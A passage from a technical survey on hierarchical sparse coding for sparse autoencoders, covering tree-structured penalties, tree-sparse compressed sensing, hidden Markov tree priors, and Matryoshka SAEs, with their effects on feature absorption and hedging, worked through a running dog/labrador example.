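The first term is the single-block penalty from the section on group penalties, which is lowest at t = −0.5. The second term is lowest at t = 0, and the sum is lowest somewhere between the two. For w = 1, the sum is 2.41 at t = 0, 2.34 at t = −0.5 and 2.83 at t = −1, and its minimum is 2.30 at t ≈ −0.31.

For the ℓ∞ version, the first term becomes the larger of 1 + t and √(1 + t²). For negative t, √(1 + t²) is larger, so the penalty is (1 + w)√(1 + t²), which falls as t rises to 0. For positive t, the penalty is 1 + t + w√(1 + t²), which rises with t. So the minimum is at t = 0 for every w. The table gives the best shift for different weights, with an L1 inner norm for comparison.

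| Inner norm | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| ℓ2 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| ℓ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 row is a lasso that penalizes the labrador atom 1 + w times as heavily as the dog atom. Part of the protection against absorption therefore comes from the child's heavier penalty, but that penalty alone does not prevent absorption when w is below 0.41. Under the other two norms, complete absorption is never optimal for this pair. At t = −1 the dog atom's weight is zero, and increasing it adds nothing to the penalty to first order, while the labrador atom's weight falls.

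How far the child atom tilts towards a depends on the inner norm and on w. The user chooses both, and the data cannot correct either choice. The ℓ∞ norm's solution of t = 0 also depends on the equal strengths in the example. If labrador texts have parent strength 2 and child strength 1, the ℓ∞ norm penalizes only the largest weight in the dog group, which is the dog's. Moving weight from dog to labrador lowers that penalty until the two weights are equal. With w = 1 this happens at t = −0.75, where both weights are 1.25 and the labrador atom has a cosine of 0.6 with a. The ℓ2 norm selects t ≈ −0.55 for the same strengths. If the parent is weaker than the child, the ℓ∞ norm selects t = 0 again. Mairal and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm for their image dictionaries, so the resemblance between children and parents could come partly from the penalty, although the patterns in the photographs themselves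 may also be similar.

The norm discourages complete absorption only between atoms in parent and child positions, and training decides which atom sits where, so absorption can still occur between separate trees. Suppose the dictionary has several trees, and the atom (a + b)/√2 is the root of a different tree from the dog atom, again with weight 1. A labrador input then activates that atom alone, with a penalty of 1.41. If the labrador atom is instead a child of the dog atom, with w = 1, the lowest possible penalty is 2.30 with the ℓ2 norm and 2 with the ℓ∞ norm. Keeping labrador under dog gives a lower penalty only if w is below about 0.17 for the ℓ2 norm or 0.41 for the ℓ∞ norm. With equal weights, which Jenatton and colleagues used in their experiments, the tree norm would therefore favour the same absorbed dictionary as L1 when a spare root is available.

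## How much a known tree helps to recover a sparse code

When the tree and the dictionary are both known, one can measure exactly how much the tree helps. The results come from compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Let z have N entries, at most K of them non-zero, and let y = Φz be a list of M measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of the entries of z. If M is smaller than N, infinitely many vectors give the same y, but usually only one of them is sparse. Finding a sparse code is the same problem, with the activation vector as y and the dictionary as Φ, except that in compressed sensing an engineer draws Φ at random and therefore knows it.

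The standard guarantee rests on the restricted isometry property, which says that the measurements nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Φ has this property with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most K non-zero entries. If it also holds for 2K entries with δ below 1, two different K-sparse vectors cannot give the same measurements, for the same reason as under the spark condition. The isometry is the stronger requirement, since it also keeps different codes well apart when there is noise. Checking it for a given matrix is intractable in general, but a random Gaussian matrix has it with high probability once M is of order K log(N/K).

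*Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) requires the isometry only for vectors with allowed supports. In its main example the vectors are tree-sparse: their support is a connected subtree containing the root, so every active entry other than the root has an active parent. The example comes from wavelets, where each wavelet responds to changes within a window of the signal and its two children cover the two halves of that window. A sudden jump in the signal falls inside one window at every scale, so it produces a chain of large coefficients from the root down to a leaf, while smooth stretches produce only small coefficients.

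### Counting the allowed supports

With N = 1,023 and K = 10, there are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible supports without the tree constraint, so specifying one takes 78 bits. A binary tree with 1,023 nodes has only 16,796 subtrees of ten nodes that contain the root, so specifying one of those takes 14 bits. Adding levels to the tree does not change the number of these subtrees, because none of them reaches below the tenth level.

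The count enters through a theorem of Blumensath and Davies. If S is the number of allowed supports, a random matrix has the isometry on all of them, with probability at least 1 − e^(−u), when

M ≥ (2/(cδ²)) × (ln(2S) + K ln(12/δ) + u),

where c is a constant that depends on the type of random matrix. The term K ln(12/δ) is the price of preserving lengths on a single K-dimensional subspace. The term ln(2S) is the price of doing so on all S subspaces at once. The chance of failure on each subspace falls exponentially with M, and the chances for different subspaces add up, so M has to grow with the logarithm of their number.

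The table gives the sum in the brackets for K = 10 and δ = 0.1, leaving out u.

| N | Free supports | Rooted subtrees | Sum, free supports | Sum, rooted subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | 78 bits | 14 bits | 103 | 58 |
| 16,383 | 118 bits | 14 bits | 131 | 58 |
| 1,048,575 | 178 bits | 14 bits | 172 | 58 |

For free supports, ln(2S) grows like K log(N/K). For subtrees it is at most proportional to K, so M falls from order K log(N/K) to order K. The tree lowers the bound on M by 43% at N = 1,023 and by about two thirds at a million entries. The saving is smaller than the drop from 78 bits to 14 suggests, because the tree reduces the number of subspaces but not the number of measurements each one requires.

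*Forest Sparsity for Multi-channel Compressive Sensing* (Chen, Li and Huang, 2013) gives the tree bound as order K + log(N/K). This still depends on N, but only slightly, since log(N/K) is added once instead of K times. The paper also shows that if several vectors share one subtree, as the colour channels of a photograph roughly do, their combined bound includes the logarithm only once, instead of once per vector.

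The saving depends much more on the shape of the tree. Cartis and Thompson (2018), in *Quantitative recovery conditions for tree-based compressed sensing*, use a known formula for trees in which each node has up to d children. The number of supports is at most

(1/((d − 1)K + 1)) × "dK choose K".

For K = 10 this gives 14 bits at d = 2, 34 bits at d = 8 and 68 bits at d = 100. A hierarchy of features probably branches much more than a wavelet tree, since "dog" has hundreds of breeds below it and a model has many unrelated top-level features. If every atom were a direct child of one root, the tree rule would exclude almost nothing.

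### Recovery by projecting onto subtrees

The isometry guarantees that the right code is distinguishable, but an algorithm still has to find it. The simplest one that Baraniuk and colleagues analyse starts from ẑ = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the unexplained part of the measurements, r = y − Φẑ.
2. Take a gradient step on the squared error, which gives b = ẑ + Φᵀr.
3. Replace ẑ with the vector closest to b whose support is a rooted subtree of K nodes.

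Without noise, the error of b is (I − ΦᵀΦ)(ẑ − z), where I is the identity matrix. If Φ nearly preserves lengths on subtrees, ΦᵀΦ acts there almost like the identity, so the part of this error that matters is small. The true code, the old estimate and the new one each occupy a rooted subtree of K nodes, and together they occupy a rooted subtree of at most 3K nodes. It is therefore enough to have the isometry on subtrees of that size. With δ at most 0.1, the error after i rounds is at most

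2^(−i)‖z‖ + 4‖e‖,

where e is the measurement noise. After ten rounds the first term is below 0.1% of the length of z.

Step 3 requires finding the subtree on which the entries of b have the largest sum of squares, because the closest vector keeps those entries unchanged, whereas the tree-structured norm shrinks them. Growing the subtree greedily from the root can miss the best choice. Suppose the root "animal" has entry 3, its children "cat" and "dog" have entries 2 and 0.5, and "labrador", below "dog", has entry 4. With K = 3, the greedy method selects animal, cat and dog, with a sum of squares of 13.25, but the best choice is animal, dog and labrador, with a sum of 25.25.

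Cartis and Thompson (2013), in *An exact tree projection algorithm for wavelets*, solve the problem exactly by dynamic programming. Starting at the leaves, their algorithm records, for every node, the largest sum from a subtree of each size rooted there. For "dog" these sums are 0.25 with one node and 16.25 with two. The algorithm combines the children's sums at each parent, then makes a second pass from the root to find the chosen nodes. The whole algorithm takes on the order of NK operations. For irregular trees with up to D children per node, *Group-Sparse Model Selection* (2013) gives a dynamic program that takes on the order of NK²D operations.

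In their experiments, Baraniuk and colleagues used the faster condensing sort and select algorithm, which needs on the order of N log N operations. Cartis and Thompson point out that it solves a relaxed problem in which nodes can be partly selected. With K = 2 in the example, the relaxed solution takes all of "animal" and half each of "dog" and "labrador", because that pair averages 8.1 per node and "cat" gives only 4. The support therefore has three atoms instead of two. The guarantee assumes exact projection, so it does not strictly cover the experiments.

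Baraniuk and colleagues' guarantee for codes that are only approximately tree-sparse assumes that the best small subtree always lies inside the best larger one. The same example violates this assumption, because the best two-node subtree is {animal, cat} and the best three-node subtree does not contain "cat". Cartis and Thompson noted in 2018 that rooted trees lack this nesting property. Their analysis also covers approximately tree-sparse codes, but only under the assumption that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the code and of Φ.

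### Constants and noise

Baraniuk and colleagues compared CoSaMP, a standard greedy algorithm, with a version that projects onto subtrees. They used artificial signals of length N = 1,024, each made of five cubic curves with jumps between them. The tree version recovered signals with K nonzero coefficients almost perfectly from 3K measurements, while CoSaMP needed 5K. Each time N doubled, CoSaMP needed about K more measurements, but the tree version's requirement stayed the same. The researchers had first replaced each signal with its best subtree approximation, so the signals fit the tree model exactly.

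The proven constants are much larger. For binary trees and Gaussian measurements without noise, the earlier analysis implied that 8,068K measurements are enough. Cartis and Thompson reduced this to 115K for a matrix that must work for every tree-sparse vector, and to 50K if the vector is independent of the matrix. Both figures hold in the limit of large problems. For trees with four children per node, which arise for images, about 68K are enough in the independent case.

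An SAE with 64 active latents on activation vectors of 768 entries, a typical size for small language models, has 12 measurements per active atom. This is more than was needed for recovery in the experiments but far fewer than the theorems require. The theorems also don't apply to a trained dictionary, which is not a Gaussian matrix and is not independent of the codes, because training fits both to the same data.

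With noise, a tree helps surprisingly little in finding the support. Soni and Haupt (2013), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Recovering Tree Sparse Vectors from Noisy*, measurements, ask how large the non-zero entries must be for any method to identify the support reliably. If each measurement vector has length about 1 and the noise has variance σ², the entries must exceed a constant times

√(σ²(N/M) log K)

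for binary trees. For free supports, log N takes the place of log K. With N = 1,023 and K = 10, and the constants left aside, the tree therefore lets a method detect entries that are at best 42% smaller.

The hardest decision in recovering the support concerns a single atom. If the other K − 1 atoms are already known, a binary tree limits the last one to K open positions below them. Without the tree, it could be almost any of the N atoms. The noise must be low enough for the right atom to stand out from the other candidates, and the difficulty grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

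The gain is much larger if one can choose each measurement after seeing the previous ones. Soni and Haupt's procedure measures the root directly, then measures a node's children only if the node's value exceeds a threshold. This takes 2K + 1 measurements if every decision is right. The entries then need to exceed only a constant times √(σ²(K/M) log K), which is about ten times smaller in the example. No method can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. An SAE encoder cannot get this gain because it receives the whole activation vector at once. It can examine parents before children, but it cannot take new, less noisy measurements of the branches that look promising.

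### Learned dictionaries and wrong trees

All these theorems take both the dictionary and the tree as given. An earlier paper, Soni and Haupt's *Efficient Adaptive Compressive Sensing Using Sparse Hierarchical Learned Dictionaries* (2011), proves its result on adaptive measurement for a known dictionary of perpendicular atoms, but also tests the method with a learned one. Soni and Haupt used the tree-structured norm to learn 127 perpendicular atoms from 163 photographs, with the tree fixed in advance as a binary tree with seven levels. On one test image, 60 to 65 measurements gave a good reconstruction even with a small measurement budget. On another, the method did about as well as principal component analysis. Both images came from the training set, and no theorem covers the learning step.

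In the running example, if the dog atom stays at a, forcing the atoms to be perpendicular gives t = 0. This imposes conditional orthogonality as a rule, which was possible because the photographs had 16,384 pixels and the dictionary had only 127 atoms. If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular.

The isometry condition itself imposes nearly the same rule. For a pair of atoms, δ is the absolute value of their cosine, so the bound of 0.1 that the recovery guarantee assumes holds only for shifts t between about −0.1 and 0.1.

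The number of possible trees is not the main obstacle to learning one. Assigning 1,023 atoms to the nodes of a complete binary tree takes about 8,250 bits, once for the whole data set. With ten active atoms, the tree saves 64 bits on each input, so after about 130 inputs it would have saved as many bits as its description takes. However, this calculation assumes exact codes for a fixed dictionary, and which atoms are active together depends on the shift.

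A wrong tree causes error that more measurements cannot remove. Baraniuk and colleagues show that for a vector far from tree-sparse, their method needs the usual K log(N/K) measurements, and its error is then within a constant factor of the distance to the best subtree approximation. That distance does not depend on the number of measurements, and it can be large because a wrong tree forces in atoms unrelated to the input. If ten active atoms are scattered at random over a binary tree of 1,023 nodes, the smallest rooted subtree that contains them has nearly 60 nodes on average.

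When the dictionary is learned too, training can hide an error in the tree by adapting the atoms to it. Suppose the tree wrongly places "labrador" under "cat", and an input contains animal, dog and labrador, each with weight 1. With K = 3, no allowed support contains both "dog" and "labrador", because any support with "labrador" must also include "animal" and "cat". If the atoms are the true directions, the best code loses a third of the squared length. If the labrador atom is a + b, the sum of the dog and labrador directions, the support {animal, cat, labrador} reconstructs the input exactly, with weight zero on "cat". The wrong tree therefore selects t = −1, the absorption that a correct tree would have ruled out.

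## Probability models with a tree of on-off states

Under a hard tree rule, every exception in the data is an error, but a probability model can make exceptions unlikely instead of impossible. The best-known example is the hidden Markov tree, which Crouse, Nowak and Baraniuk introduced in 1998 in *Wavelet-based statistical signal processing using hidden Markov models*.

*Signal Estimation Using Wavelet-Markov Models*, a short companion paper, explains that the model is meant to capture the chains of large wavelet coefficients described in the previous section. The model gives each coefficient a hidden state, small or large. Given its state, the coefficient follows a normal distribution with mean zero, narrow for the small state and wide for the large one. The root is large with some fixed probability. Every other state depends on its parent's through a transition table with two free numbers: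 the probability P_H that a node is large if its parent is large, and the probability P_L that it is large if its parent is small.

### Judging a weak child by its parent

Suppose small coefficients have a standard deviation of 1 and large ones 4, and a child is large with probability P_H = 0.5 if its parent is large and P_L = 0.05 if its parent is small. A child coefficient of 2 is ambiguous, because its density is 0.088 under the wide distribution and 0.054 under the narrow one. If the parent is large, the child is large with probability 0.088/(0.088 + 0.054) = 62%. If the parent is small, the probability is only (0.05 × 0.088)/(0.05 × 0.088 + 0.95 × 0.054) = 8%.

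The parent's state is also unknown. Suppose the root is large with probability 0.2. If the parent's coefficient is 8, which is practically impossible under the narrow distribution, the child's probability of being large stays at 62%. If the parent's coefficient is 1, the parent is large with probability 9%. The child's coefficient of 2 raises this to 11%, since a 2 is more likely below a large parent than below a small one. The child is then large with probability 0.11 × 62% + 0.89 × 8% = 14%.

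The upward-downward algorithm does this calculation for a whole tree. The upward pass starts at the leaves. For each node and each possible state of its parent, it computes the density of the data at and below the node. For the child in the example, this density is 0.071 if the parent is large and 0.056 if it is small. Multiplying these numbers by the parent's own density in each state combines the child's evidence with the parent's. The downward pass then starts at the root and adds the evidence from the rest of the tree to each node. With n nodes and K states, the running time is proportional to nK².

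In a large tree, the intermediate numbers shrink exponentially until a computer rounds them to zero. *Computational Methods for Hidden Markov Tree Models* (Durand, Gonçalvès and Guédon, 2004) solves this by computing probabilities conditional on the data, which takes about 50% more computation. It also gives an algorithm for finding the most probable assignment of states to the whole tree.

Training uses the same two passes to learn the transition table and the variances. It alternates between inferring the states and re-estimating these parameters, and converges to a local maximum of the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. Romberg, Choi and Baraniuk, in *Bayesian tree-structured image modeling using wavelet-domain hidden Markov models*, found this training computationally demanding and proposed two versions of the model with fewer parameters.

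The model treats siblings as independent once the parent's state is known, which does not suit features like labrador and poodle. *An efficient solution to Hidden Markov Models on trees with coupled branches* (2024) lets the states of siblings depend on each other. For binary trees, the running time then grows with K³ instead of K², where K is the number of states, so with two states the work only doubles.

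### Exact zeros and how to fit them

A spike-and-slab prior replaces the narrow distribution with exact zero. He and Carin combined it with a tree in 2009 for compressed sensing with wavelets. *Tree-Structure Bayesian Compressive Sensing for Video* (Yuan, Llull and colleagues, 2014) gives a complete model of this kind. Each coefficient is a normally distributed weight multiplied by an on-off variable, whose probability of being on depends on whether its parent is on. These probabilities have their own priors, centred on 0.5 when the parent is on and on 1/N when it is off, where N is the total number of coefficients.

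The second probability has to be tiny in a large tree. Song and Dogandžić (2012), in *A Max-Product EM Algorithm for Reconstructing Markov-tree Sparse Signals from Compressive Samples*, give the share of active nodes at level l as

P_l = P_{l−1} P_H + (1 − P_{l−1}) P_L.

With P_H = 0.5 and P_L = 0.05, the share of active atoms settles at 9% in the deep levels, which would be about 1,490 active atoms in a dictionary of 16,384. Reducing that to about 64 would require a P_L of about 0.002.

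Inference is also harder than in the original hidden Markov tree, where one observes every coefficient directly. In compressed sensing, as in a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, each measurement mixes many coefficients. Two atoms far apart in the tree can then compete to explain the same measurement, and the upward-downward algorithm alone no longer gives the exact answer. There are several approximate methods:

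- Sampling redraws one unknown, or a block of them, at a time, given the current values of the rest. The share of draws in which an atom is on estimates its probability.
- Variational methods replace the true distribution of the unknowns with a simpler one, usually treating them as independent, and adjust it to fit. He, Chen and Carin (2010), in *Tree-Structured compressive sensing with variational bayesian analysis*, did this for the spike-and-slab tree.
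- Message passing, which Som and Schniter used in *Compressive Imaging using Approximate Message Passing and a Markov-Tree Prior* (2011), treats the combined effect of all other coefficients on each one as normal noise. That turns the problem back into a hidden Markov tree, and the method alternates between the two steps.

Song and Dogandžić point out that sampling and variational methods scale badly, and that this form of message passing performs poorly when the columns of the measurement matrix are strongly correlated. A dictionary has such correlations when a child atom points partly in the same direction as its parent. Their method starts with the same gradient step as the algorithm of Baraniuk and colleagues in the previous section, but then finds the most probable states and coefficients on the tree instead of the best subtree of fixed size. This second step is exact, and no round lowers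 the probability of the solution. However, the method returns a single solution without uncertainty estimates and assumes the tree's probabilities are known.

### Small coefficients instead of zeros

*Multiscale Shrinkage and Lévy Processes* (Yuan, Rao and colleagues, 2014) compared He and Carin's spike-and-slab tree with a model that never sets a coefficient to exactly zero. In the second model, each coefficient has its own scale, and most scales are close to zero. A child's expected scale is proportional to its parent's share of all the scales at the parent's level, so parents with large scales tend to have children with large scales. With the scales fixed, the most probable code minimises the squared error plus a weighted L1 penalty, whose weights are smaller for coefficients with larger scales.

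They reconstructed images of 128 × 128 pixels from random measurements. The table gives the quality in decibels for one standard test image, "Barbara".

| Measurements per coefficient | Shrinkage tree, sampling | Shrinkage tree, variational | Spike-and-slab tree, variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26.83 | 26.50 | 25.26 |
| 0.5 | 28.51 | 28.50 | 27.25 |

The shrinkage tree was also about 1 decibel better on the other images they tried. They attribute the gap to the many small but non-zero wavelet coefficients in photographs. The spike-and-slab model sets these to zero and treats their contribution as noise. It therefore overestimates the noise and shrinks the remaining coefficients too much. In a separate denoising test, the shrinkage model reached 30.40 decibels with the tree and 29.18 without it. A Bayesian method that learned its dictionary but used no tree reached 30.31.

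These results favour a tree over no tree, but the advantage over exact zeros may not carry over to activation vectors. If a network's features are truly absent from most inputs, zeros are the right model. A code without zeros also does not mark which features are active, so one can check only whether a child is much stronger than its parent, not whether it is active without it. The variational version took more than three minutes for one image on a laptop (100 iterations at about two seconds each), whereas an SAE encoder needs a single fast pass.

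### Penalties and probabilities

Many penalties correspond to a prior. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (Montanari, 2010) shows that the lasso finds the most probable code when each coefficient has an independent prior that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. For on-off states, the equivalent penalty for switching an atom on is ln((1 − P)/P), where P is its probability of being on. In the example above, the penalty for a leaf is zero below an active parent and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 below an inactive one, so the tree is soft. A strict tree has P_L = 0, which makes the penalty below an inactive parent infinite and enforces the hierarchy constraint on every code, including non-negative ones, where the tree-structured norm often fails to.

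The tree model also gives the probability that a feature is on. For the weak child, this is 62% or 14%, whereas a penalty would return only on or off. These probabilities depend on the prior, so lowering P_H from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, reduces the 62% to 29%. Montanari stresses that the prior used for inference need not match the true distribution.

### The shift t when every version fits

When the dictionary is unknown, Bayes' rule gives it a probability distribution too. In the running example, the dog atom is fixed at a, and the labrador atom can be any direction in the plane of a and b that allows non-negative weights. Measured from b, these directions run from 45 degrees towards a, where t = −1, to almost 90 degrees away from a, where t is very large. If the prior makes all these angles equally likely, t lies between −0.5 and 0.5 with probability 39%, above 0.5 with probability 47%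 and below −0.5 with probability 14%. The median is 0.41.

Every value of t reproduces every input exactly. If the prior on activations also favors no value of t, the odds between any two values of t stay the same however many inputs are observed. A flat prior on the weights of a and b − ta has this property, because changing t shears the set of possible weights without changing its area.

Realistic activation priors are not indifferent, and they count once per input, while the prior on directions counts only once. Suppose each weight has an exponential prior with rate 1, which corresponds to an L1 penalty on non-negative codes. With atoms of length 1 and very little noise, the density of a labrador input, averaged over all codes with both atoms on, is

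√(1 + t²) × e^(−(1 + t) − √(1 + t²)).

This is 0.14 at t = 0, 0.22 at t = −0.5 and 0.32 at t = −0.9. After 20 labradors, the odds of t = −0.9 against t = 0 have risen by a factor of about 25 million. The distribution over t narrows as data arrive, but the activation prior alone determines which value it narrows around.

A different activation prior leads to the opposite answer. Suppose the model learns a single distribution for the strength of the dog atom, whether or not the labrador atom is on. At t = 0 the dog weight is 1 on every dog, and a very narrow distribution fits. At t = −0.5 the weight is 1 on other dogs and 0.5 on labradors, so the distribution has to be wider and gives the data a lower probability. The data are therefore more probable at t = 0 than at nearby values of t. Using this prior amounts to assuming that the network represents "dog" equally strongly on labradors and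 on other dogs, which cannot be confirmed from the activation vectors.

One rival remains. At t = −1 the dog atom is off on labradors and has weight 1 wherever it is on, so a narrow distribution fits again, and the on-off states have to decide. Take the earlier proportions of 75% inputs without dogs, 20% with other dogs and 5% with labradors:

| Prior on the states | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Independent states | t = −1 |
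| Soft tree, transition table learned freely | a tie between t = 0 and t = −1 |
| Strict tree | t = 0 |

If the states are independent, each with its own learned frequency, the average log-probability per input is 0.062 higher at t = −1, which after 1,000 inputs amounts to odds of about 10²⁷ to one in favour of absorption. A soft tree removes this advantage but does not reverse it, because its learned table can describe the data exactly at both values of t. At t = 0 the labrador atom is on in 20% of the inputs where the dog atom is on and in none of the others. At t = −1 the labrador atom is never on together with the dog atom and is on in 6.25% of the remaining inputs. Only a prior that makes children more likely to be on when their parents are on, such as the one in the video model, favours t = 0.

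Learning the tree together with the dictionary would not resolve the problem, because both versions need a link between the two atoms. The wavelet models avoid it by fixing both the basis and the tree. Yuan, Rao and colleagues leave learning a tree-structured dictionary to future work. There are also priors over the tree, such as the nested Chinese restaurant process for topic models, which a later section describes.

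## Matryoshka training: nested dictionaries with a loss at every size

The hierarchical priors so far need a tree, or at least groups of atoms, before training starts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the tree with an order. The latents form a numbered list, and the user chooses several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, the last of which is the whole dictionary. The autoencoder computes one code for each input and then reconstructs the input n times, from the first m₁ latents, the first m₂ latents and so on. Each of these sets is a prefix of the list. The loss adds up the errors,

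‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²,

where x̂_i is the reconstruction from the i-th prefix. With a single size, this is the loss of a flat SAE. The small dictionaries sit inside the larger ones like Russian nesting dolls, which gives the method its name.

Training determines each feature's position in the list. This produces an order rather than a tree, so identifying which latents are parents of which takes a separate step, described in a later section.

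### Why a hole in the parent is expensive

Suppose the dog latent is in the first prefix, the labrador latent joins only in the second, and the dog atom stays at a. On a labrador input the dog weight is 1 + t, so the first prefix leaves the error b − ta, with squared length 1 + t². The second prefix reconstructs the input exactly for every t, so the total squared error is lowest at t = 0, where it is 1. Under full absorption (t = −1), the dog latent is off, the first prefix reconstructs none of the input, and the squared error is 2. Absorption adds one unit of squared error on each labrador input for every prefix that contains dog but not labrador, or four units with four such prefixes.

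The loss leads to t = 0 because it pushes the dog weight towards the value that best reconstructs the input without the labrador atom. The residual left for the labrador atom is then perpendicular to the dog atom. The nested loss therefore makes the dictionary conditionally orthogonal, whichever version the network uses.

If both latents first appear in the same prefix, absorption adds no reconstruction error, because every reconstruction uses both of them or neither. If they first appear in different prefixes, slightly lowering the parent's activation still adds little error. Moving t from 0 to −0.1 raises the first error by 0.01, while the L1 of the full code falls by 0.095. Under an L1 penalty, some slightly negative t therefore always gives a lower loss than t = 0.

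### Experiments on three scales

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data from a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, in which a child could be present only with its parent. In a flat L1 autoencoder with 20 latents, the parent latents stayed off whenever a child latent was on. The Matryoshka version, trained with ten prefix lengths drawn at random for each batch, kept its parent latents on and matched the true directions with small errors. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training to reach the true average number of active features, 1.23, helped it, but that number is unknown for a real network.

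The second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily and Sue, which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for both names and a general female-word latent that also fired on them. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs.

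The main experiment trained a Matryoshka SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens. The SAE had 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Sparsity was enforced with batch top-k, which keeps the largest weights across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs around a fixed average. The table compares the Matryoshka SAE with a flat batch top-k SAE at an average L0 of 40. The absorption rate comes from the first-letter test of the spelling experiments.

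| Measure | Matryoshka | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The drop in absorption is large, but the test suits the method. First-letter features are common and single-word features are rare, so parent and child probably enter in different prefixes, which is when the nested loss protects the parent.

Matryoshka training also reduced composition, in which one latent stands for a combination of concepts such as "red triangle". The atoms were less similar to one another, and when Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on them, it explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for the atoms of flat SAEs. On 35 binary classification tasks about professions, sentiment, language, code and news, the Matryoshka latents did better than the flat batch top-k latents at every sparsity. They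 also did better than all six alternative architectures in two tests of how well one concept can be removed without disturbing others.

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse and take about 50% longer to train. When the reconstruction replaced the network's activations, next-word prediction was worse than with some other SAEs at low L0 but comparable at higher L0. On small models that play chess and Othello, where the true board features are known, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and fell behind when more than about 150 latents were active.

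### Later measurements by others

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested several SAE types on large artificial data sets with known features. The standard set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees with mutually exclusive siblings. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features. Each latent was scored as a detector of the feature closest to its atom. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88, and the atoms closest to the true directions, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the depth of the trees varied, but the averages combine parents and children, so they do not show how many parent-child pairs the SAEs recovered.

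In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared, on vision models, SAE methods that impose a hierarchy directly or through training constraints. They distinguish hard absorption (t = −1 in the running example) from a soft form (t between −1 and 0), in which the parent's activation falls as the child's grows. They measure the soft form by the rank correlation between a parent's activation and that of its most active child. The learned features offered a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically reduced the quality of those hierarchies. The soft form may persist partly because a small drop in the parent's activation adds little to the loss.

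### The tilt of a narrow prefix

So far the dog atom stayed at a, but training can move it too. Suppose that the first prefix consists of the dog latent alone and that a fifth of dog inputs are labradors. The best direction for the dog atom follows from a short calculation. If the atom points at an angle θ from a towards b and each input gets its best weight, the average squared error per dog input is

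0.8 sin²θ + 0.2 (1 − sin 2θ).

This is lowest where tan 2θ = 0.5, at θ = 13.3 degrees. The best single direction is about 0.97a + 0.23b, with an error of 0.153 compared with 0.2 for a itself. Adding a little of the labrador direction slightly increases the error on other dogs and greatly reduces it on labradors. The tilt is smaller when the child is rarer, and would be 3 degrees if only 5% of dog inputs were labradors.

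The full objective also includes the losses of the prefixes that contain the labrador latent. The tilt raises these losses, because these prefixes can reconstruct labradors without it, and on other dogs it leaves an error that a non-negative weight on the labrador atom cannot correct. The table gives the best compromise, with no sparsity penalty, for a given ratio of the total weight on losses without the labrador latent to the total weight on losses with it.

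| Relative weight of the losses without labrador | Tilt | Dog atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.9° | 0.999a + 0.05b |
| 1 | 7.0° | 0.99a + 0.12b |
| 4 | 10.9° | 0.98a + 0.19b |
| Only these losses | 13.3° | 0.97a + 0.23b |

The best labrador atom is perpendicular to the tilted dog atom, so the two turn together. With two equally weighted prefixes, the Matryoshka loss is lower for a pair turned by seven degrees than for the original pair. A weight of 4 corresponds to five equally weighted prefixes, with labrador only in the last.

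In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found the same tilt by training an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular artificial features. The parent occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child occurred on a fifth of those. The latent learned a direction whose cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent, close to the 0.24 that the arithmetic gives. They also calculated the loss of a single latent for two other proportions, and in both the best direction lay between the parent and the sum of parent and child. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because adding the child direction does not make the latent fire on more inputs.

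This effect, called feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption. It arises when a feature has no latent of its own, and it gets worse in narrower dictionaries. It does not require a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated and only one has a latent, that latent gains a negative component of the other. An early latent for one sibling could therefore point partly away from a sibling that has no latent yet.

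Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old atoms contained parts of features that had no latent, they should lose those parts once the new latents represent those features. They therefore measured how much further the old atoms moved along the new ones than along random directions. The effect was strongest in SAEs with at most 4,096 latents and was still present at 65,536. Because the early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues conclude that the method reduces absorption but increases hedging.

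If the encoder row for the dog latent is a + tb, the shift t is negative under absorption and positive under hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix loss its own weight, hoping the two errors would cancel. On artificial data with one parent and three children, the errors cancelled when the inner loss had weight 0.25 and the outer loss had weight 1. A larger inner weight led to hedging and a smaller one to absorption.

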